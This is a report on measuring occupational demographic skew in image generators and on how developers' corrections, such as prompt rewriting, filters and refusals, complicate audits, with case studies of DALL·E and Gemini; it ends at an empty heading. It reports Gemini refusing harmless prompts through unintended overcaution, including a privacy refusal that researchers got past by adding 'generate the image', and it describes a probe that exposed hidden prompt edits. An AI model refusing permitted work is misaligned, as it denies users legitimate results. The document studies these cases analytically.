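# How developers' changing bias corrections affect the measurement of occupational feedback loops in AI

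## Occupational skew, feedback loops and developer corrections

Generative AI models produce text or pictures in response to a written prompt. Many prompts name an occupation without describing a person, such as a request for a photo of a nurse, a short story about an engineer, or a list of invented job applicants. The model adds details such as the nurse's face and the engineer's name or pronoun. These details follow patterns in the model's training data, where some groups hold some jobs far more often than others. Occupational skew is the gap between a group's share in a model's outputs for an occupation and its share in a stated baseline, the figure a researcher compares the outputs with.

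People publish generated pictures and texts, look at them and sometimes act on them. This process is a feedback loop if it changes the data, beliefs or decisions from which later models learn. A correction is any step developers take to try to change the demographic make-up of outputs, and they revise their corrections from one version to the next.

*Stable Bias* (2023), an early audit by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, shows one way to measure occupational skew. The researchers took 146 occupations from official US labour statistics and put each into the prompt "Photo portrait of a …". They ran the prompts through three text-to-image systems: OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone can download. The people in the pictures are invented and have no gender to look up, so the researchers also generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender and an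 ethnicity. They sorted these into 24 clusters of similar pictures and recorded which cluster each occupational picture most resembled. Finally, they ranked the occupations by women's share of the US workforce in each and divided them into five bands.

In the middle band, women held 47.1% of the jobs, but only 32.2% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 fell into clusters associated with the word "woman". The pictures were closer to the workforce at the extremes, with 8.5% in the most male band, where women held 7.5% of the jobs, and 83.0% in the most female band, where they held 86.8%. A group's level is its average share across occupations, which for women was about 39% in the pictures and 47% in the workforce. Its slope is how strongly its share follows the real differences between occupations. The slope was nearly as steep in the pictures as in the workforce, since women's share rose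 by about 75 points from the most male band to the most female in the pictures and by 79 in the workforce. A developer can raise the level without removing the slope, for instance by adding women to a fixed fraction of all requests.

### Baselines

Suppose that women hold 22% of programming jobs and that a model shows women in 40% of its pictures of programmers. That share is 18 percentage points above women's share of the workforce and 10 points below parity. Two auditors can therefore count the same pictures correctly and disagree about whether they show too many women or too few, because they use different benchmarks.

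Gupta and Brown (2026) took the 22% figure in *Newer Is Not Fairer* from US statistics for 2023. Their study of Stable Diffusion scores both the distance from 50% and the gap to the workforce. Other researchers choose one measure. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) tests whether outputs depart from a 1:1 ratio, so a model that reproduced the actual workforce of a male-dominated trade would fail. The appropriate measure depends on whether the auditor wants to compare outputs with a goal of equal shares or with the workforce as it is.

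Workforce statistics are also an imprecise benchmark. In the 2025 averages of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, women were 18.5% of computer programmers, 20.3% of software developers and 36.8% of web developers. A model that showed women in 30% of its pictures of "a person who writes code" would overrepresent them relative to programmers and software developers, but underrepresent them relative to web developers. The drop from 22% to 18.5% is not clear evidence of a trend either, because the 2025 averages leave out October, when a government shutdown stopped the survey, and the bureau warns that they are not strictly comparable with other years.

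The match between a prompt word and an official category can matter even more. For "cleaner", Gupta and Brown had to combine janitors, about 29% of whom are women, with maids and housekeeping cleaners, about 89% of whom are. They used a weighted average of 46% and advised caution with it. "Scientist" covers both physicists, about 20% of whom are women, and psychologists, about 75% of whom are.

The choice of country for the labour data can also affect the result. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, compared image models with German employment statistics. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, used both US and global data and found that the result for one model, Google's Imagen 4 Fast, changed direction between them. Its pictures exaggerated the gender imbalance of occupations by 0.6% relative to the US figures and reduced it by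 2.0% relative to the global ones. Both numbers are close to zero and based on 50 pictures, so the reversal is weak evidence about the model, but the choice of data could still determine whether a headline uses "amplifies" or "reduces". The labour figures are also uncertain, because Contreras asked four language models to find them and took the median of their answers, which typically differed by four or five points.

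A third possible baseline is the human-made material the model learned from. Comparing outputs with this material shows whether the model has added anything to the pattern it received. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) makes this comparison for Stable Diffusion and LAION, the public collection of captioned pictures it was trained on. At first the model seemed to amplify the gender patterns in the data. But the test prompts were worded differently from the captions, and they left gender open while many captions stated it. When the researchers used the captions themselves as prompts, the amplification was minimal. This baseline matters most for a feedback loop, because a loop can only shift the training material if the outputs differ from it. It is also the hardest to obtain, since outsiders cannot inspect training data that a company keeps private.

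### Three channels

*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) groups the feedback loops in automated decision systems by the part of the system that a decision feeds back into. It covers systems used for recommendations, lending or hiring, but three of its loop types also apply in some form to generative models.

The first runs through training data. In one example from Pagan and colleagues, a hiring algorithm learns only about the skills of people the employer hired, so past decisions determine the evidence for future ones. With a generative model, the route can be shorter. A user publishes a generated picture of an engineer, a later web crawl collects it, and a developer trains the next model partly on that crawl. Pagan and colleagues did not measure this path. Its strength depends on how much generated material the crawl collects and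 how much the developer filters out.

Outputs can also change what people believe about jobs. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, and 85% of the results showed White men. They then ran an experiment with 100 people, who repeatedly saw six faces of different race and gender and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. Before seeing any generated pictures, participants chose the White man 32.4% of the time. After seeing a series of them, three at a time for a second and a half, they chose him 38.2% of the time. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such rise. The experiment measured only participants' answers and doesn't show how long the effect lasts. To complete a loop, people with altered beliefs would have to write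 the stories, choose the stock photographs or caption the pictures that end up in later training data.

In the hiring channel, outputs influence who gets a job. Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), studied people who chose job candidates with the help of racially biased AI recommendations. The study had 528 participants and used simulated AI models, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025). Without AI, or with neutral advice, people chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates, according to the trade publication HR Dive. With moderately biased advice, they preferred whichever group the AI favoured. Participants picked the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, according to *BiasLab* (2026), a framework for measuring bias in language models.

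The experiment concerns race and covers only the step from advice to choice. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, an article on the same experiment, names hiring as a field where feedback loops can exist. Hiring would affect a model slowly, because new hires gradually change who holds an occupation and then who appears in its photographs and biographies. They would also change the official statistics, so the workforce baseline would shift along with the outputs that auditors compare with it.

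### Skew and direction of drift

Skew describes a model's outputs at one moment. The direction of drift is whether a feedback loop raises or lowers a group's share of the training data over successive rounds, and it depends on how the model's outputs compare with that data. Discussions of biased AI often predict that if a model shows too few women in an occupation, its successors will show even fewer, but this does not follow from the skew alone.

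The model in the earlier example shows women in 40% of its pictures of programmers. If 100 of its pictures join a pool of 900 human-made pictures, 30% of them of women, women's share of the pool rises to 31%. If women had appeared in 45% of the human-made pictures, the same 100 additions would have lowered their share to 44.5%. In both cases the model's outputs are above the workforce share of 22% and below parity, so comparing them with either benchmark does not show which way the pool will drift. Researchers who build such loops in the laboratory use an equation to track the mixing over many rounds, but the dependence on the pool is already visible after one round.

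Something similar holds for beliefs, where the relevant comparison is with what people already think. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments in which 782 people received AI advice about the character of strangers whose faces they saw. Stereotypical advice strengthened the participants' gender stereotypes, and advice that went against the stereotype reversed them. However, unexplained advice against the stereotype carried over less well than advice that confirmed it. The experiments deal with character traits, not occupations, but they give reason to expect that a corrected output also influences its viewers in the direction of the correction.

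Pagan and colleagues conclude that feedback loops can perpetuate, reinforce or reduce bias. They also advise against relying on the labels "positive" and "negative" loop. In systems theory a positive loop amplifies a signal, but other writers call a loop positive when its result is desirable. A loop that steadily worsens discrimination would be positive in the first sense and negative in the second.

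Skew in outputs is easier to measure than drift, since it takes only a list of prompts and a way of classifying the results. Measuring drift requires observing the data pool, people's beliefs or hiring at several dates, and estimating how much the model's outputs contributed to any change. Even a well-measured skew is therefore not evidence that a feedback loop exists. Where a loop is plausible, an auditor still has to measure today's outputs to know which way they lean.

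### Where developers intervene

A commercial image or text service consists of several components, and a developer can correct its outputs at four places.

| Place | Example of a correction | What an outsider can see | Can it change without a new model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removing, adding or reweighting pictures and texts | The data, if the developer publishes them | No |
| Post-training | Rewarding answers that show a more even mix of people | The effect, if the developer releases versions from before and after | No, although the product may keep its name |
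| Prompt | Adding "female" or "Black" to a request that named no group | The rewritten prompt, if the service returns it | Yes |
| Finished output | Blocking pictures, or selecting among several | Refusals, but not a silent selection | Yes |

Post-training covers the training stages that come after a language model has learned from its main body of text and that shape how it answers. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) traces changes in occupational skew through these stages. Prompt rewriting is the automatic editing or expansion of a request before the model acts on it. It is called diversity injection when it adds terms for gender, ethnicity or another group that the user did not mention.

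Steps that developers take for other reasons can also shift the shares. Luccioni and colleagues point to filters that remove explicit pictures from training data, and describe the biases of safety filters and prompt enhancement as poorly understood and largely undocumented. Developers can also overcorrect, either by pushing outputs past the stated baseline or by applying a correction where none was called for, as happened with Google's Gemini image generator in 2024.

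Corrections applied to the prompt or the finished output matter most to anyone repeating an audit, because a developer can change them overnight on its own servers without changing the model. From outside, the result may look just like better training. Contreras found large differences between commercial models and suggested that they came from more balanced data, debiasing during training or, most likely, rewritten prompts and filtered outputs. The suggestion is reasonable, but it is a guess, because the study had access only to what the services returned. One Amazon model declined nine of the 75 prompts, mostly those about authority figures, which suggests some kind of filter but doesn't show where it is applied or what else it does.

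### The auditor's problem

In their audit, Luccioni and colleagues could be fairly confident about Stable Diffusion, whose components are open. DALL·E 2 was available only through OpenAI's interface, so they could not control for hidden additions to the prompt or for filtering. They also did not know whether they were using the same model from one day to the next.

In a single audit, researchers can state this limitation and accept it, since users receive the corrected pictures anyway. It becomes more serious when someone compares several audits to look for a feedback loop. Suppose an auditor sends the same prompts to a service in two successive years, and women's share of the programmers pictured rises from 25% to 35%. The developer may have started adding "woman" to more requests, or may have trained a new model on different data. Earlier outputs with more women than the pool may have entered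 the training data and raised the share, which would be a loop. A loop may also have pushed the underlying model towards fewer women while a stronger correction hid the decline. The two sets of pictures do not contain enough information to attribute the ten-point rise to one of these causes or to divide it among several.

Switching the correction off, even if a developer allowed it, would solve only part of the problem. It would show the auditor what the model had learned from its data, but the pictures that people publish, see and perhaps use in hiring are the corrected ones. The correction is therefore part of any feedback loop that exists, and each time the developer changes the correction, different pictures enter the loop.

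## Prompt rewriting in DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

OpenAI corrected for bias in its image generator DALL·E several times in 2022 and 2023. It reweighted DALL·E 2's training data and later began adding words to users' prompts. For DALL·E 3, it had GPT-4, the language model then behind ChatGPT, rewrite the prompts. OpenAI publicly described each step, at least in outline, yet researchers who audited DALL·E 3 still found skews in opposite directions.

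### Filtering and reweighting the training data

The reweighting corrected a skew that OpenAI's own data filters had caused. DALL·E 2 was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, and OpenAI used automatic filters to remove violent and sexual ones before training. To measure the filters' effect, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier image model, GLIDE, with identical settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full dataset produced more men than women, while the other produced almost only men.

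OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the filters might be biased. It had also set the filters to miss as little prohibited material as possible, accepting many false positives as a result. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, and most of that material broke no rule.

A larger-scale check of the captions showed that filtering cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and that of "man" by 6%, so captions mentioning women became about 9% rarer relative to those mentioning men. This modest shift across the whole collection doesn't show how many pictures of female chief executives disappeared, which would matter more for the prompt "a ceo".

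OpenAI gave some of the remaining pictures more influence during training instead of putting the removed ones back. It illustrates this with a collection of pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. If a filter removes 75% of the dog pictures and 50% of the cat pictures, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance.

Real pictures don't come sorted into such groups, so OpenAI trained a classifier to predict whether a picture came from the full or the filtered collection, using equal numbers from each. If *p* is the estimated probability that a picture came from the full collection, its weight is *p* / (1 − *p*). A picture with *p* = 0.8 is four times as likely to appear in the full collection as in the filtered one, so its weight is 4. OpenAI kept the classifier simple because a stronger one might have learned the filters' exact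 decisions and missed the broad kinds of picture that had become too rare.

With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" both came within 1% of their original values. The correction aimed only to match the unfiltered collection, and OpenAI left the biases in that collection for later work. A model that matched the collection perfectly would still show more men than women as chief executives.

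OpenAI changed its filters again for DALL·E 3, loosening the broad ones for sexual and violent pictures and adding narrower ones. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the model's bias against showing women. An auditor who found more women in DALL·E 3's pictures than in DALL·E 2's might therefore be seeing the effect of a looser filter for sexual content.

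### The change of July 2022

In July 2022 OpenAI announced a technique to make pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It worked "at the system level" when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender, as in OpenAI's example, "firefighter". *A Sign That Spells* (Offert and Phan, 2022) dates the announcement to 18 July.

The only figure OpenAI gave for the effect was that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. If this is a simple ratio of percentages, the share of users who said so could have risen from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%, but it could not have started above about 8%. The announcement did not include the number of users, the list of prompts, or the share of women or of any ethnic group in the pictures. A user could also truthfully report diverse backgrounds in a set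 of pictures that showed only men.

OpenAI did not say how the technique worked. According to Offert and Phan, the Twitter user Andy Baio tested it on the day of the announcement by giving DALL·E 2 the unfinished prompt "a sign that spells". Some of the pictures showed people holding signs with words such as "woman", "black" or "Asian". Baio concluded that OpenAI was adding such words to some prompts, but not all. The test works because a word added to the end of the prompt completes it, and the model then draws that word on the sign.

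*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female' to some image prompts* (New Scientist, 2022) reported similar results from Richard Zhang of Adobe Research. Given the prompt "a person holding a sign that says", DALL·E 2 produced a Black woman with a sign reading "BLACK". Asked for pixel art of a stick figure in front of a text sign, it drew a man above the caption "BLACK MALE". Jamie Simon, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the magazine that generated images rarely contain coherent text unless that text is in the prompt.

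OpenAI then confirmed the method these examples suggested. A spokesperson told New Scientist that when a prompt described a generic person, the system instructed DALL·E 2 to add a race and gender, "with weights based on the world's population". This diversity injection had a stated baseline, which did not depend on who holds a job. About half the world's population is female, so prompts for a firefighter and a nurse would be equally likely to have the word "woman" added.

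If the system adds a gender to half of all requests and chooses "woman" in half of those, an occupation for which the model alone would show no women rises to 25% women, and one for which it would show only women falls to 75%. The gap between them shrinks from 100 percentage points to 50. The method therefore flattens the slope, but it raises the level only if women's average share was below one half. OpenAI did not publish the fraction of requests it changed, so outsiders could not calculate the real effect.

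The model itself stayed as it was. Casey Fiesler, an AI ethics researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, called the change "a band-aid" in The Daily Beast's *Image Generators Like DALL-E Are Mimicking Our Worst Biases*, because the results were less biased but the bias remained inside DALL·E.

Two early studies of DALL·E 2 give different impressions of how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) saw a range of skin tones and of masculine and feminine features in the model's pictures of occupations, and credited the safeguards. They presented examples rather than counts, and they also found stereotypes that the safeguards did not prevent. When they asked for a disabled woman leading a meeting, the visibly disabled person in the picture appeared to be listening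 to someone else.

*Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) reports how often women appeared in pictures generated through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send requests. The researchers collected 50 pictures of people for each prompt of the form "a portrait of a …". Women were almost absent from the pictures of CEOs and computer programmers. Across occupations, women's share of the pictures had a correlation of 0.84 with their share in US labour statistics, but the two shares were within five percentage points of each other in only eight of 43 occupations.

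Under the assumptions above, about 12 of the 50 CEOs would have been women. OpenAI had used "CEO" as an example of a prompt the technique covered, so the near-absence of women suggests that the technique was inactive or very weak for these API requests. Neither study establishes whether OpenAI treated its website and API differently at the time, and the same uncertainty applies to DALL·E 3.

### How ChatGPT rewrites a request

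With DALL·E 3, rewriting became a normal part of making a picture. A request in ChatGPT went through these steps, according to OpenAI:

1. Classifiers and lists of blocked terms check the conversation, and ChatGPT can refuse the request.
2. GPT-4 turns a short request into a longer description. It follows a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that apply before the user types anything.
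3. During this rewriting GPT-4 removes the names of public figures and replaces brands with generic objects. If the request leaves the people open, it may also specify attributes such as gender and ethnicity, which OpenAI calls "grounding".
4. DALL·E 3 makes a picture from the new description.
5. Another classifier examines the picture and can block it.

In a trial with early users, DALL·E 3 mostly showed people who were White, young and female. This pattern covers all kinds of requests, so it doesn't show what DALL·E 3 would produce for a particular job. OpenAI then tuned the third step by changing the instructions to GPT-4 so that its descriptions would specify more diverse people. One illustration in the system card shows pictures for "A portrait of a veterinarian" before and after the change.

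Rewriting prompts with GPT-4 gave OpenAI less direct control over the demographic shares in its images. In 2022, DALL·E 2's system drew the added terms at random with fixed weights. GPT-4 generates them as it rewrites each prompt, so the share of women depends on both its instructions and its own tendencies. OpenAI acknowledged that the resulting mix might not match the population of any particular culture or region.

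OpenAI also had stronger versions available. It scored six set-ups on how well the rewriting matched the behaviour it wanted, using a scale meaningful only for comparing them. The original instructions scored 60.8 and the tuned ones 64.0. Having another language model revise the description again raised the score to as much as 77.1. OpenAI launched with the 64.0 version because of trade-offs between speed, performance and user experience. It could have added the extra revision later without changing DALL·E 3.

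Rewriting also introduced errors that matter for an audit. It added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles to a request about tiny potato kings in a potato kingdom, a clear case of overcorrection. Terms describing one person could also change how another person looked. In one scene, describing the guitarist as "Asian" made the violinist look Asian too, although the prompt didn't state her ethnicity.

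Baum and Villasenor (2024) examined rewritten prompts in March and April 2024 for *Rendering misrepresentation*, a Brookings commentary. Their request for "a group of rich people" was rewritten to begin with "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but a typical rewrite of "rich people" did not mention diversity. The phrase "a group of" seemed to trigger the addition. Even with the added wording, slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures of the group showed some diversity of skin tone.

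Results were worse for prompts about one person. All 20 pictures of "a successful person" showed someone who appeared to be a young white man. None of GPT-4's 20 rewritten descriptions mentioned gender, ethnicity or age, but they did include details such as a tailored suit and a luxury watch, which may have made DALL·E 3 more likely to show a young white man. A service can therefore rewrite every prompt without applying any demographic correction.

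### Audits that disagree

Four studies counted men and women in DALL·E 3's pictures of occupations, with differing results. *The Digital Mirror* (Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala, 2025) found very few women, whereas *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Zoya Hammad and Nii Longdon Sowah) found a majority of women in nearly every profession. *Prompting Away Stereotypes* (Raza, Powers and colleagues, 2025) also found more women than men in most of the occupations tested. *Effect of Gender Fair Job Description on Generative AI Images* (Böckling, Marquenie and Siegert, 2025) found mostly men in technical jobs and a more even split in social ones.

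| Audit | When and how | Prompts | Sample | Women | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leppälampi and colleagues | March–April 2024, paid ChatGPT account | English: "An image of a speech therapist" | 311 usable pictures, 85 occupations | 39 pictures, or 12.5% | Normal in ChatGPT, but rewritten prompts not reported |
| Hammad and Sowah | After February 2024, exact date not given, API | English: "a Doctor" | 50 pictures for each of 30 professions | Majority in 28 of 30 | Active in every response |
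| Raza and colleagues | Date not given, API | English: "A CEO in an office" | 10 pictures for each of 5 occupations | 30% to 90%, depending on occupation | Not stated in the main text |
| Böckling and colleagues | Date and access not given | German and English: "Generate a picture of a group of geologists" | 210 pictures, one per prompt | In English, 28% in technical jobs and 53% in social jobs | Not stated |

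Leppälampi and colleagues grouped the occupations by women's share of each occupation's workforce in Finland. In occupations where over 90% of workers are women, 46.8% of DALL·E 3's pictures showed women. The figure was 8.9% where women hold 60% to 90% of the jobs, and 3.2% in balanced occupations. Across the two groups of male-dominated occupations, only one picture showed a woman. The researchers also asked for pictures of students and professors in eleven fields, and 84 of the 86 usable pictures showed men.

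The API results look as if they came from a different product. Hammad and Sowah report that women made up 78% of the CEOs, 82% of the surgeons and 73% of the pilots in the images. A survey they cite puts women's actual share of pilots at 5.8%. In the small sample of Raza and colleagues, women were 70% of the CEOs and 60% of the software engineers but only 30% of the nurses. This partly reversed the usual pattern, with women overrepresented among CEOs and software engineers and underrepresented among nurses, relative to the workforce.

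The conflict already appears in the raw counts, so the choice of baseline can't explain it. The list of occupations can't easily explain it either, because the Finnish list contained about as many female-dominated as male-dominated occupations and women were still scarce.

The results may differ because DALL·E 3 changed over time. Hammad and Sowah cite an earlier study at Charles Sturt University in which women made up only 29.7% of DALL·E 3's pictures of medical professionals, and suggest that OpenAI changed the system between that study and theirs. A change between the Finnish study and theirs can't be ruled out either. But Hammad and Sowah ran their tests during Google's suspension of pictures of people in its Gemini generator, which began in February 2024, so their pictures and the Finnish study's may have been made only weeks apart.

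The access route is a better candidate. OpenAI stated in 2023 that the API and ChatGPT sometimes had different safeguards and could therefore produce different results. Through the API, OpenAI's system turned "A Doctor" into a description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. When Hammad and Sowah added a request not to modify the prompt, the system still rewrote it, this time describing a Middle Eastern man in his forties. The rewritten prompts often specified gender before DALL·E 3 generated an image. Hammad and Sowah quote such descriptions but do not count the genders named in them, so it is unclear how much of the surplus of women came from the rewriting and how much from the image model.

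The closest evidence for ChatGPT is the Brookings test from the same two months as the Finnish study. Its 20 descriptions of a successful person left gender open, and DALL·E 3 depicted men. If ChatGPT treated "An image of a physicist" the same way, that would explain the Finnish result. Nobody can check this now because Leppälampi and colleagues did not report the rewritten prompts.

The ethnicity of the people pictured gives indirect evidence of whether prompts were rewritten. OpenAI described the people in DALL·E 3's uncorrected pictures as mostly White. Yet in the neutral-prompt pictures of Raza and colleagues, between 60% and 100% of the people in each occupation appeared Asian, counting only those labelled Asian, Black or White. That is hard to explain unless something had added ethnic terms to the prompts. By contrast, the Finnish researchers noticed mainly light-skinned people, though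 they did not measure this systematically, and Böckling and colleagues counted 156 Asian people and 21 other people of colour among roughly 1,600 figures. Signs of diversity injection therefore appear mainly in the audits that found many women. Four studies with different prompts can't prove that diversity injection explains the differences in the share of women, but it fits the results better than a change in the underlying model does.

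The number of pictures per request may also have affected diversity. Leppälampi and colleagues had to prompt ChatGPT repeatedly to get four pictures of each occupation, which they suggest as a possible reason for the low diversity. A language model can vary descriptions that it writes together, but when it writes only one, it has no others to balance it against. If the researchers made the requests in one conversation, earlier descriptions might also have influenced later ones, in which case the 311 pictures would provide less evidence than 311 independent pictures.

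Böckling and colleagues found that the wording of German prompts affected the share of women in the images. German job titles have masculine and feminine forms, and the masculine plural traditionally also covers mixed groups. In technical jobs, women made up 28% of the people shown when the prompt used the masculine form and 37% when it used both forms. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the researchers' significance test implies, because the test treated every person as a separate observation, although each picture contained about nine people who shared a prompt. English prompts also produced 28% women, so the use of German can't explain the gap between this study and the API audits. That share is between the workforce figures the researchers cite, about 34% for the US and 16.2% for Germany.

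DALL·E 3's underlying model may not have changed between the Finnish and API results, but a researcher who placed them on one timeline might infer that it had gone from showing almost no women in most jobs to showing a majority of women in nearly all of them. Repeating the ChatGPT test would no longer resolve the question, because in March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 with GPT-4o's built-in image generation as the default in ChatGPT.

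### Tests that vary only the instructions

Experiments that change only the instructions and keep the image model fixed give cleaner evidence than comparisons between audits. Raza and colleagues ran such an experiment with five image models and five occupations, making ten pictures of each occupation with a neutral prompt and ten with a prompt that also explicitly asked for diversity.

Women's share rose in 13 of the 25 combinations of model and occupation, fell in six and stayed at 100% in the other six. In seven of those 13, it rose to 100%. DALL·E 3 went from 70% to 100% women for CEOs and from 60% to 100% for software engineers. Grok-2, the image model of Elon Musk's company xAI, went from no women to only women in both jobs. In Google's Imagen 4.0, women's share of nurses fell from 100% to 40%.

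Ten pictures are a small sample, and a result of ten women out of ten is compatible with an underlying share of about 70%. The largest shifts are still too big to be due to chance. They also suggest that a request for diversity can produce uniformity because diversity is a property of a set of pictures and the model makes each picture separately. If the model responds to the request by showing someone who departs from the stereotype, it can make the same choice every time. OpenAI's 2022 method avoided this problem by drawing the added term at random for each request.

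*Aligned but Stereotypical* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) examined the system prompt, the part of the process that OpenAI tuned for DALL·E 3. The study used openly downloadable image models that rely on a language model to interpret the request. In these models the language model passes on a numerical representation of the text instead of a rewritten prompt, so the researchers decoded that representation back into words. For neutral job prompts, the decoded text often contained gendered terms, but it contained far fewer when the researchers removed the system prompt. The decoded text and the finished pictures agreed on demographic attributes in 64% of cases, so the text stage explains only part of what appears in the pictures.

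The skew score runs from 0, for equal shares, to 1, and is averaged over gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. For simple occupation prompts, removing the system prompt lowered the score only slightly, from 0.859 to 0.845 in Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.847 in SANA1.5. Replacing the system prompt with a fixed instruction to be fair slightly increased skew in both models, to 0.880 and 0.872. However, the score doesn't show the direction of the skew and would be the same for ten men as for ten women, so it can't distinguish a correction that failed from one that overshot.

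Instructions tailored to each request worked better. Park and colleagues had the language model look for stereotypes that each prompt might invite, then write its own system prompt to counter them. This lowered the scores to 0.804 in Qwen-Image and 0.746 in SANA1.5. Across all their prompts, the score for gender alone fell from 0.925 to 0.816 in Qwen-Image and from 0.906 to 0.771 in SANA1.5. Both models were still far from equal shares.

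## Google's Gemini image generator in 2024

In February 2024 Google suspended the Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people, three weeks after introducing the feature. A correction meant to vary the people in the pictures had also changed the race and sex of historical figures. Google explained in outline what had gone wrong but gave no numbers, so outsiders have had to use other evidence to work out how large the correction was and where it was applied.

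### From launch to return

On 1 February 2024, Google added image generation to Bard, the chatbot it soon renamed Gemini (*Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features*, 2024). Users then posted pictures it had generated of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era. Requests for pictures of white people often failed, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. The posts show that Gemini could produce such pictures, but they can't be used to estimate how often it did, because people share striking results and leave out ordinary ones.

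On 21 February Google admitted "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions", and the next day it paused Gemini's generation of all images of people, according to Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini temporarily halts AI-generated images of humans amid uproar* (2024). Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024) reported that critics, including Elon Musk, had called the company "woke". On 27 February Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and promised a relaunch within weeks.

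Google took six months to bring back pictures of people, announcing their return on 28 August (SiliconANGLE, 2024). According to Google's *New in Gemini*, paying subscribers would get them first, in English, through a new image model called Imagen 3. The announcement mentioned technical improvements and better tests but did not describe any change to the demographic correction. Free users still had no access in October, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Powerful AI Image Generator is Now Available on Gemini* (2024), and gained it later, 9to5Google reported.

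### What Google confirmed

On 23 February, Google published its explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, by senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024). Raghavan wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but that this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", so pictures showed the wrong people. He added that the model had "over time" become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

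Raghavan did not say what period "over time" covered. If the model became more cautious after launch, two audits a week apart could have produced different results even if Google had not announced a new version. If the change happened during development, users would have seen the same behaviour throughout.

He also did not say what the tuning consisted of. The word could mean training a model further, instructing a language model that rewrites requests, or both. Outsiders interpreted it differently. Michigan Public's article used the phrase "fine-tuning" error, and "fine-tuning" usually means further training. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the incident to diversity instructions in prompts. Baum and Villasenor discussed it alongside a "diversity filter", but they had inferred that filter from tests of DALL·E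 3, whose prompt rewriting OpenAI had documented. Google's explanation neither confirms nor rules out hidden prompt editing in Gemini.

Google's own tests provide better evidence of where the correction was made. Raghavan wrote that Google had built the feature on the image model Imagen 2. Google later tested Imagen 2 by itself, generating 100 pictures for each of 140 professions, and published the results in its technical report *Imagen 3* (2024). Of these pictures, 71% showed people with one of the three lightest tones on the ten-tone Monk scale, and 0%, after rounding, showed people with one of the two darkest. Only 30% of the faces that a classifier could confidently assign a gender looked feminine. A model with these defaults is unlikely to have made the Founding Fathers Black unprompted, so the correction was probably in something Google added for the chatbot. However, the version of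 Imagen 2 that Google tested may have differed from the one in Gemini.

If a language model did write the image descriptions, its own tendencies would also have affected the images. *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) found that only 1% of software engineers and 6% of CEOs were male in short stories by Gemini 1.5 Pro, a text model of the same year, compared with 80% and 69% in US labour statistics. But 95% to 100% of the construction workers in its stories were male and almost none of the nurses were, so the model did not treat every occupation the same way.

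### Refusals as missing data

The refusals that Google named as its second cause can distort audits that count pictures. Suppose an auditor requests 100 pictures of CEOs and 100 of nurses, and women appear in 20% of the CEO pictures and 80% of the nurse pictures, or 50% overall. If the service then refuses 60 of the CEO requests at random, the auditor gets 40 pictures of CEOs, eight of them showing women, and 100 of nurses, 80 of them showing women. Women's overall share rises to 63%, although their share within each occupation is unchanged.

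Reporting each occupation separately solves this problem only if refusals do not depend on who would have appeared. They could, because a service may refuse after it has drafted a description or made a picture. If 100 requests for an engineer would have produced 60 men and 40 women, and a filter blocks half of the men, the auditor counts 40 women in 70 pictures, or 57% instead of 40%.

An auditor who records refusals can at least calculate limits on what women's share would be without them. If *N* requests produce *n* pictures, and *w* of those show women, the share would lie between *w* / *N* and (*w* + *N* − *n*) / *N*. In the engineer example, that is between 40% and 70%. The range is wide, but it includes the true figure of 40%, while the simple count is off by 17 points.

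The 57% figure is the right one for studying a feedback loop, because a refused picture can't enter a later training set or influence a viewer. A study of what the model learned about engineers would also need to account for the refused pictures.

In October 2024, soon after Gemini's return, Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues (2025) asked it for photographs of hospital executives for their study *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*. Gemini at first refused, citing privacy. The researchers added "generate the image" to the prompt and obtained all 400 pictures they wanted. Their percentages describe those pictures, and a later auditor who used the original wording might get a different sample or none.

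### The factuality tax

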